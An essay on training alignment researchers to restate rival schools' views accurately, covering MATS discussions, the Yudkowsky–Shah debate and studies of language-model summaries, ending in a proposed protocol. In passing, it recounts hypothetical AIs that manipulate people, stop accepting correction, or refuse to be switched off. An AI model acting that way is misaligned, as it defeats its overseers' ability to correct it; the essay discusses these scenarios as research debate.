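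I would change the last step. A trainee in agent foundations and one in prosaic alignment could easily write a joint report recommending more theory and more experiments, which would give each what they wanted without revealing whether they disagreed about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. I would instead ask the group for one question that the two sides expect to have different answers, and whose answer would change what at least one side works on.

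A trainee who states a rival's view perfectly may still not find the crux, because the rival may not know it. Shah conceded that this could be true of him. A commenter on *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* argued that an ITT reproduces what people say without necessarily explaining why they say it, mostly because people aren't good at introspection. Eyal and colleagues recommend asking people what they think, but they also accept that answers can be inaccurate when people try to explain their own mental processes.

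The discussion between the MATS director and the letter's writer was an unplanned search for a crux. After the writer explained their views at length, the director found much more agreement than expected and listed four remaining disagreements. One was whether redesigning the economic and political incentives around AI is a useful way to align it. The director called this a much clumsier way of shaping AI than training it. The writer replied that they had never meant incentives to be enough on their own, only one part of a set of methods.

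The writer then suggested that people's opinions about this probably depend on a deeper question, which is whether a mind is mainly a matter of what is inside it or of how it interacts with its surroundings. That can't explain much of their disagreement, because the writer was very unsure about the question and the director was somewhere in the middle. The director's next reply contained a better candidate for the crux, which is whether it is more feasible to train an AI to behave well whatever it encounters or to change the world enough to do without such training. The director could see why someone might think the training impossible, but thought that changing the world would be harder still. They needed several long replies to reach this question, even though both were trying to be clear.

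Attempting an ITT can also show that two people shouldn't be debating yet. A commenter under *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* observed that one person in a debate often understands the subject much better than the other, and that the best outcome is for both to realise this and turn the debate into a lesson. If someone who holds the rival view can state the trainee's view but the trainee can't do the same in return, the trainee should probably ask questions instead of looking for a crux.

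### Choosing what to work on

Better research questions would be the most valuable result of the exercise, but there is less evidence for this benefit than for the others. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) at least measured whether disagreement gave people more ideas. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, who was working with the researchers, disagreed with the rest, making the same comments in every group. In some groups this member seemed sincere. In others the member played devil's advocate, and their real opinion was either unknown, the opposite of what they argued, or the same as what they argued.

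Afterwards, each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. Only sincere disagreement led people to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who believed every word did no better than the other two advocates, even though the only difference from the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had asked for the role. This is surprising, and neither the abstract nor Nemeth's later account in Spirituality & Health gives the number of participants, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the comparison between kinds of advocate. The broader finding fits the experiment with 201 employees and managers.

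A researcher also has to choose questions that could prove them wrong. Psychologists study this with Wason's rule-discovery task, in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and try to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether each set fits. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two", propose 8, 10 and 12, hear that this fits, and never discover that any rising numbers would fit. They would learn more by trying a falling or irregular sequence than by continuing to confirm their first guess. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, people who had learned to use opposites in the task solved it more often.

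A trainee in prosaic alignment could use the same approach by asking what a critic from agent foundations would expect to go wrong with a method, then testing that first. This is harder for a trainee in agent foundations, who has no equivalent of the experimenter in Wason's task to say at once whether a guess fits. But a prosaic critic could still suggest a difficult case, such as a language model that seems to pursue a goal in one conversation and ignores it in the next, and the trainee could check whether their definition handles it.

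How much a trainee gains from choosing a school carefully also depends on how many approaches the field needs. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi has argued that it needs far more conceptual approaches than it has. A trainee who agrees might restate the existing schools' views to find an assumption they all share, then start from a different one. The person who wrote the letter to MATS thought five to seven approaches would probably be best, or even fewer, because researchers and time are limited. On that view, the trainee should join an existing school, and it may not matter much which. The letter writer expected that any more than three or four scientifically sound approaches would together cover nearly all of the complexity of human values, which gives a trainee less reason to spend weeks comparing schools.

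The MATS director replied that the programme didn't try to maximise originality. MATS wanted trainees to combine reading across disciplines, deep technical knowledge and careful thinking about how they know things. In winter 2022–23 it ran workshops on research strategy, in which trainees practised breaking problems down, and it provided regular one-to-one help from staff who weren't their mentors. It also planned workshops on originality for the following summer. One technique it listed was "builder/breaker", in which one person proposes a method and another looks for a situation where it would fail.

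This teaches some of the same skills as an ITT, but the breaker has to find a flaw in a proposal and doesn't need to know why anyone believes in it. MATS may have changed its curriculum since 2023. Neither it nor any other alignment programme appears to have published results from an exercise in which trainees restated a rival school's view for someone who holds it to check. Programmes could test fairly easily whether such an exercise affects what trainees work on, by assigning it to a random half of an intake and comparing how many in each half change their projects. They would still have to judge whether the changes were improvements, which might take years.

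### What the exercise costs

Studying a rival's view takes time away from research. A commenter on *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* thought that learning an unfamiliar way of thinking well enough to pass an ITT is almost always wasted effort. They didn't recommend ignoring it, since they often found it enlightening to glimpse a few more parts of it. They valued being curious about how someone thinks, without the extra work of learning to imitate them.

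A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that choosing the wrong project would waste 300 hours of a trainee's time. If a trainee spends six hours writing a page about a rival's view and discussing it with someone who holds it, the exercise saves as much time as it takes if it prevents that mistake for one trainee in 50. If preparing for a strict blind test takes 100 hours, it has to prevent the mistake for one trainee in three. I made these figures up, and they leave out the other person's time, but the difference between the two versions is so large that better figures probably wouldn't reverse it.

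Trainees can also waste hours if nobody corrects their restatements as they go. In one online discussion, somebody had spent hours trying to pass another person's ITT. The other person later said the hours hadn't been productive, because the attempt didn't seem to have succeeded. This surprised a reader, who had seen no earlier sign that the person considered the restatement less than completely accurate.

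Some rival views are simply wrong, and a trainee can't study all of them, so a mentor should choose a rival school that would change what the trainee works on if it were right. If the trainee would do the same research whether or not shard theory is true, they can put off restating it. Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere disagreement makes people think more widely even when the dissenter is mistaken, but they counted thoughts and solutions, and a theorist can have plenty of both while working on the wrong problem.

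Trainees may also benefit from trying the problem themselves first. One person in the field has argued for giving far more money to promising newcomers who want to tackle the core difficulties of alignment independently, even if that means taking it from established lines of research. A newcomer who has spent a month trying to define a goal, and has seen three definitions fail, will more easily understand why agent foundations researchers care about definitions. A month earlier, the same person might have described those researchers' views fluently but without substance. But a newcomer who works alone for too long may grow attached to a framing before hearing any objection to it.

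The holder's time is the hardest requirement to reduce. If 30 trainees each need an hour from one of the same ten people, each of those people spends three hours on every round of the exercise. Mentors could save some of that time by starting with arguments that holders have already had in public. A trainee could read Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky without the comments, write down whether Yudkowsky would expect an AI to share each of two human concepts, "electron" and "easy to understand", and then read Yudkowsky's comment.

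## How does the exercise turn into a polite summary?

A trainee can write about a rival school, show the text to someone who holds its views, get a friendly reply, and still have written a summary that doesn't explain why anyone holds them. The invented polite answers about shard theory and agent foundations have this fault. Such summaries seldom result from bad faith, because everyone involved usually has some small reason to let a vague sentence pass.

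### Wording that both schools can accept

A holder and the trainee's own colleagues can each read "AI could help with alignment research if people supervise it carefully" in their own way. Yudkowsky described how such sentences work in his November 2021 chat with Shah. When asked how powerful an AGI that "just helps humans" would be, its defender can picture it giving people complete recipes for molecular factories, and answer that it is powerful enough to save the world. When asked how safe it is, the defender can picture it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem, and answer that it is perfectly safe. Each answer may be sincere, but no single AI fits both. Yudkowsky thought optimists stayed abstract because any specific plan of theirs would look obviously wrong.

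Shah didn't think this was true of him, and replied that he had the same trouble with stories of doom. He could follow the part where a hostile AI designs a pathogen, but not how people had built the AI or why it had turned out hostile enough to kill everyone. A pessimist can also imagine a brilliant schemer when asked why AI is dangerous, then something like today's systems when asked why anyone will build it soon.

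Both sides therefore have to face the same check, which is to be asked for a specific case. Yudkowsky and Shah went on to do this. Yudkowsky imagined a larger successor to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games. It would be trained on video games, internet text, puzzles and robot tasks until it started manipulating people because their behaviour affected its results. Shah doubted that this would happen so quickly but accepted most of the scenario, and asked why developers couldn't train the AI to do what people consider right. Yudkowsky asked for an example. Shah suggested an AI that answers tweets and emails while users mark its replies as good or bad.

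Yudkowsky replied that any task big enough to save the world would be very unlike that training, and that he expected the AI to stop accepting correction when it took on such a task. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either safety or danger. Neither man changed his mind, but they had found a disagreement that a sentence about careful supervision would have left out.

A mentor can test a trainee's sentence the same way, by asking what task the AI performs, who checks the work and what happens if they miss a mistake. If the trainee describes a different AI when the questions move from usefulness to safety, the sentence was too vague. The mentor can then ask the holder of the view and someone from the trainee's own school what they would expect in that case. If they expect the same thing for the same reasons, the sentence hasn't captured their disagreement.

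Shah also said that simple stories about the future are wrong and complicated ones sound implausible, whether they end well or badly. A holder might reject a case on either ground. The mentor should then ask what the holder would expect if the case did happen, which doesn't commit anyone to predicting it.

### Borrowed words and improved reasons

A trainee can learn a school's terms and use them in sentences that sound right, without drawing the conclusions someone who holds its views would draw. Experts do this too. In the same chat, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed "corrigibility" for some time before they noticed that they meant different things. Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word, meant whatever keeps an AI from wanting to kill you after you have built it slightly wrong. Shah meant something closer to a process by which the AI finds out what people want. An assistant that asks many careful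 questions but won't let anyone switch it off once it is sure of the answers could count as corrigible in Shah's sense but not in Yudkowsky's.

One sign of borrowed vocabulary is that the terms appear in the same combinations as in the holder's essays. The trainee may also get stuck when the mentor asks for the same point without the key word. A stronger check is to give the trainee a case that nothing they have read covers. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a similar test, showing them an AI researcher's earlier papers and asking how that researcher would approach a problem from a newer, different topic. Three doctoral students judged 100 answers from each of two models, one per researcher. They thought 0% of one model's answers and 2% of the other's carried over the researcher's way of thinking,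 while more than half simply imitated the earlier research.

When the models saw papers on the new topic, simple imitation became rarer, but the success rates rose only to 1% and 4%. The judges weren't the researchers whose thinking the models were imitating, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Newer models may also do better. But the design would still suit a mentor, because imitation is easier to spot when the topic changes.

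A trainee who finds a holder's reason weak may also replace it with a better one, often without noticing. The holder may approve of this steelman because it makes the view look good. A mentor should suspect this substitution when the strongest reason in the text is also the one the trainee's own school would find most persuasive. The mentor can check by asking the holder, "Would you still believe this if that reason turned out to be false?" A holder who immediately says yes probably never relied on that reason.

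### What the trainee's own group rewards

A mentor who shares the trainee's mistakes about the rival school will comment mostly on style, or praise the trainee for being balanced. To check for this, the mentor and the holder can each mark the same text, sentence by sentence, before seeing the other's marks. If the mentor accepts a sentence that the holder rejects, the trainee may well have learned the mistake from the mentor.

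The trainee may also worry about how a sympathetic answer will look to colleagues. Mohamed Hussein and Christian Wheeler (2024) studied this worry in American politics, in seven main experiments with 5,286 participants. Stafford describes the basic design in *The costs of being open-minded*. Participants imagined that Twitter had recommended an account to John, a member of their own party, and that the account belonged to someone from the other party. Some read that John followed the account because he wanted to listen to this perspective, and others that he blocked it because he didn't. Participants thought much better of John if he had blocked it. Hussein and Wheeler found the same pattern when they asked about attending an opponent's rally or lecture.

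But people don't punish open-mindedness in general. *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* (Gelfand, 2024) reports that participants admired someone who listened to the same opinion from a member of their own party, or from a person whose party they didn't know. They could also approve of listening to an atypical opponent, such as a Democrat from Texas who likes country music. The penalty seemed to depend on a belief that opponents are immoral, since participants who didn't think the account's owner was immoral didn't think less of John for following it.

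Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens inside a research group. Stafford thinks the effect is real but notes that people's survey answers may not match how they treat others, and that the effect may be weaker where people know more about each other. Agent foundations researchers probably regard shard theorists as mistaken colleagues. If Hussein and Wheeler are right about the cause, listening to a shard theorist should do little harm to a trainee's reputation and might even earn respect.

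A trainee could have much more to lose if the group thinks the rival school's work is making AI more dangerous. In an online discussion of MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, one participant said it would be "a pretty bad situation" if trainees consistently did good research there and then went to OpenAI to make AI more capable. A trainee whose colleagues feel this way may not want to write a convincing case for taking such a job.

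This kind of caution shows in phrases such as "they claim" and in reminders every few lines that the writer disagrees. A mentor can reduce it by assigning the exercise to the whole group, because a trainee doing an assignment hasn't chosen to engage with the view, whereas John chose to follow the account. The mentor can also let only the person who holds the view read the first draft. It may help if the group has met that person. In one version of the experiments, people minded less about listening to an opponent if they knew that the opponent enjoyed an evening stroll.

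### The holder who says it looks fine

A busy person who holds the framework has little reason to explain a subtle error to a stranger, since it is quicker and kinder to say that the text looks fair. A first draft that comes back without corrections should make a mentor suspicious, because even Shah's draft needed many.

The mentor can make a polite answer harder to give by asking the person who holds the view, "Which sentence is furthest from what you believe, and which of your reasons is missing?" That person then has to look for faults in the summary, whereas "Is this fair?" is easy to answer with a yes.

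It also helps if holders think about their own view before they read the trainee's version, for example by writing two sentences giving their main reason. Otherwise, a fluent answer may persuade them that its reason is the one they would have given. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people similarly wrote down their opinion on a public question before rating a summary of what others had written.

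If the mentor still doubts that the holder is reading carefully, they can add a false sentence to the text and tell the holder that it contains one. In a statement of shard theory, the false sentence might say that the order of training makes no difference to an AI's values. If the holder misses it, they probably haven't read the text closely enough for their approval of the rest to mean much.

### An answer that changes nothing

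A trainee can satisfy the holder of the rival view and go straight back to the project they chose before the exercise. The project may still be the right one. But a trainee who can't say what they would do differently if the rival view were right hasn't connected it to their own work.

In the MATS discussion, one participant estimated that between a third and a half of the projects in the programme's fifth cohort were in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. They thought the alignment field would be meaningfully worse off today if strong engineers had kept going into that area on the word of a few senior researchers, without the skills to judge how useful it was. MATS later moved away from this concentration. A trainee in that cohort might have been able to state the case against interpretability perfectly, but this would have helped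 the field only if it affected their choice of project.

The check is a short written account that names one of the rival's claims and says what the trainee would start or stop doing if it were true. A trainee in agent foundations might write:

> If dangerous failures show up first in weaker models, my definition of a goal should fit something in a current model. I'll spend two weeks trying to apply it to one. If I can't, I'll have to decide whether the model has no goals or my definition is wrong.

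"I would change nothing" is also an acceptable answer if the trainee can explain why the project is worth doing whichever school is right.

### Text written by a language model

A language model can write a polite summary in seconds. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays that people wrote for *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. It found that 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene and giving up on total sterility. The newspaper invited its writers, presumably because they would disagree, so the gap may exaggerate how varied people's opinions usually are.

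In another part of the study, which came closer to an ITT, the researchers gave each model a writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asked it to write from that person's point of view. Even when the writer changed, only 18.4% of a model's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of people's. People more often mentioned a specific case or remedy, while the models tended to write hedged generalities that are hard to disprove.

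A mentor who used a model to grade these essays might not notice the problem. When a human essay and an AI essay made the same main argument, five of the six automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested favoured the AI essay in at least 89% of debates.

A model can change a text's meaning even when asked only to tidy it up. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. The researchers gave Claude Haiku, a small model, the essay and an expert's feedback, and asked it to correct only the grammar. In Haiku's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

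In a trial with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues also found nearly 70% more neutral essays with heavy use of a model. Participants with access to the model chose how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have used it more.

There is less evidence on whether models can state a view in a way that satisfies its holders. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude models should be able to pass an ITT by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support", but its evaluation measures whether Claude is equally helpful to both sides. A model graded Claude's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. A model that described both sides equally vaguely might also score well, and Anthropic didn't ask Democrats or Republicans whether they recognised their own views.

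*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asked people to rate AI summaries and found that general-purpose models predicted those ratings poorly, with correlations no higher than 0.4. Each rating came from one person, so even an excellent judge couldn't have matched them perfectly. But a mentor shouldn't use a model this unreliable in place of the person who holds the view. The summaries also tended to under-represent minority opinions, which could be a problem for a school as small as agent foundations.

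The trainee might even get the critics' version of the view. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) found that models speaking as members of certain demographic groups often sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The researchers suspected that this happens more often when outsiders write more about a group than its members do. The same could happen with shard theory.

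Models have improved greatly since some of these tests, and none of the tests used alignment researchers as judges, so a current model may state a rival school's view better than one would expect from the figures. But a mentor would learn nothing about the trainee from a model's answer, even a perfect one.

Simon Lermen, who took part in MATS twice, has proposed testing applicants to programmes like it without internet access or language models. His questions include why a system trained by reinforcement learning might start seeking power, and why we should or shouldn't expect to get only one critical chance. He also suggested that applicants choose one of a few leading figures in AI safety and restate that person's basic views under the same conditions. This would be close to an ITT, except that nobody who holds those views would judge the answers.

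A commenter thought that applicants could easily game Lermen's questions. They could memorise good answers to any questions they expected. A closed-book test can show that a trainee remembers a view, but the mentor needs an unfamiliar case to find out whether the trainee can reason with it.

### What a model can still do

A model may be more useful for questioning a trainee than for writing the answer. It could play a prosaic researcher interviewing the trainee as a possible colleague and asking why they expect failures to show up early. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) reports a five-week experiment with similar practice among 25 students in a graduate psychotherapy course. Students rated the activity 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness when they received AI feedback on their role-play and reflected on it line by line, and 4.61 when they received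 no feedback and reflected only on the session as a whole. These ratings are opinions and don't show whether the students became better therapists.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a student assembly in which AI characters spoke for people who weren't represented. Students liked that the characters pointed out perspectives they had missed, but some found the characters' questions too general. A mentor could make a model's questions more specific by giving it writing by the person who holds the view and a particular case to ask about.

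The model's answers may also reflect the trainee's assumptions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics and found that changing a loaded term moved their position by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, while changing the premise of the question moved it by 1.14. A trainee who asks why prosaic researchers ignore the danger of having only one chance may therefore get an answer that presents the trainee's own framing as the rival's view. Trainees should ask neutral questions and not tell the model which school they belong to.

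An AI rival may also give in too easily. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) found that comments GPT-4 wrote while posing as supporters of American presidential candidates were hard to tell from real ones. But the model was better at generating agreement than dissent, and a trainee learns little from an opponent that concedes quickly.

Having models argue with each other while the trainee reads along would not help much either. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) analysed 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful as people and justified their claims about as well, but they began with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. The discussions also did little to make the agents' preferences fit their reasons more consistently, especially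 on ethically contested questions. A debate between one model playing a shard theorist and another playing an agent foundations researcher could look serious but contain much less disagreement than one between two real people.

Practice with a model works best as preparation for meeting the holder. The trainee can note the questions that neither they nor the model could answer convincingly and use the holder's time for those.

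### A proposed protocol

A mentor could combine these checks into one exercise. Nobody appears to have tried this on alignment trainees, and the times are guesses.

1. The trainee reads the rival school's work and practises with a model if they like. They then put everything away and spend 45 minutes writing up to 300 words in the first person, as a holder. The text must include a specific case and something that would change the holder's mind.
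2. The mentor adds one false sentence. The holder writes down their own main reason, then reads the text, looks for the false sentence and says which of the others is furthest from their view and what is missing. The mentor marks the text separately, and the trainee revises it.
3. The mentor describes a case that the trainee hasn't read about or discussed. The holder writes what they would expect and why, while the trainee predicts the holder's answer. Someone from the trainee's own school also answers, to check that the case divides the two schools.
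4. The trainee writes half a page on what they would now do differently, or on why they would change nothing.

For the third step, a mentor in agent foundations might use this case. An AI has accepted correction in thousands of tests, and a company wants to put it in charge of a six-month project with other AIs working under it. The company first gives the same project to a weaker model, and nothing goes wrong. How much should that trial reassure the company?

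A prosaic researcher might find the result quite reassuring if the two models are similar enough, while Yudkowsky would presumably find it much less reassuring. A trainee who has learned only that prosaic researchers value careful testing can say the trial was a good idea, but not how much it should reassure anyone. The mentor should compare reasons as well as conclusions, since the trainee could guess "quite a lot" without understanding why.

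The holder would need perhaps 40 minutes. Writing from memory under a time limit is harder for people who write slowly or work in a second language, so the mentor could let them answer aloud. The protocol also depends on one holder, whose opinions may be unusual for their school of thought.

### When a polite summary is enough

A summary might take half an hour, and the trainee can write it without help from someone who holds the view. It can also help people get along, as Rapoport intended with his rule. In a tense conflict, a text that both sides accept may be useful even if it leaves out the crux. A summary is good enough for a reading group, or for deciding which researchers to invite to a workshop. But the mentor should not treat a holder's friendly reply to it as evidence that the trainee understands the view.

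One commenter who replied to Lermen thought that being able to explain the pros and cons of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's strategies had mattered more when the field was short of conceptual work. The commenter thought most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, so programmes should look for technical skill. Another participant answered that senior researchers have long had more ideas than time, and that trainees who understand AI safety better might choose different projects.

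They may have had different trainees in mind. A summary is enough for an engineer building software that every school will use, but someone about to spend two years on one school's central question has much more to lose by misunderstanding the people who think it is the wrong question.
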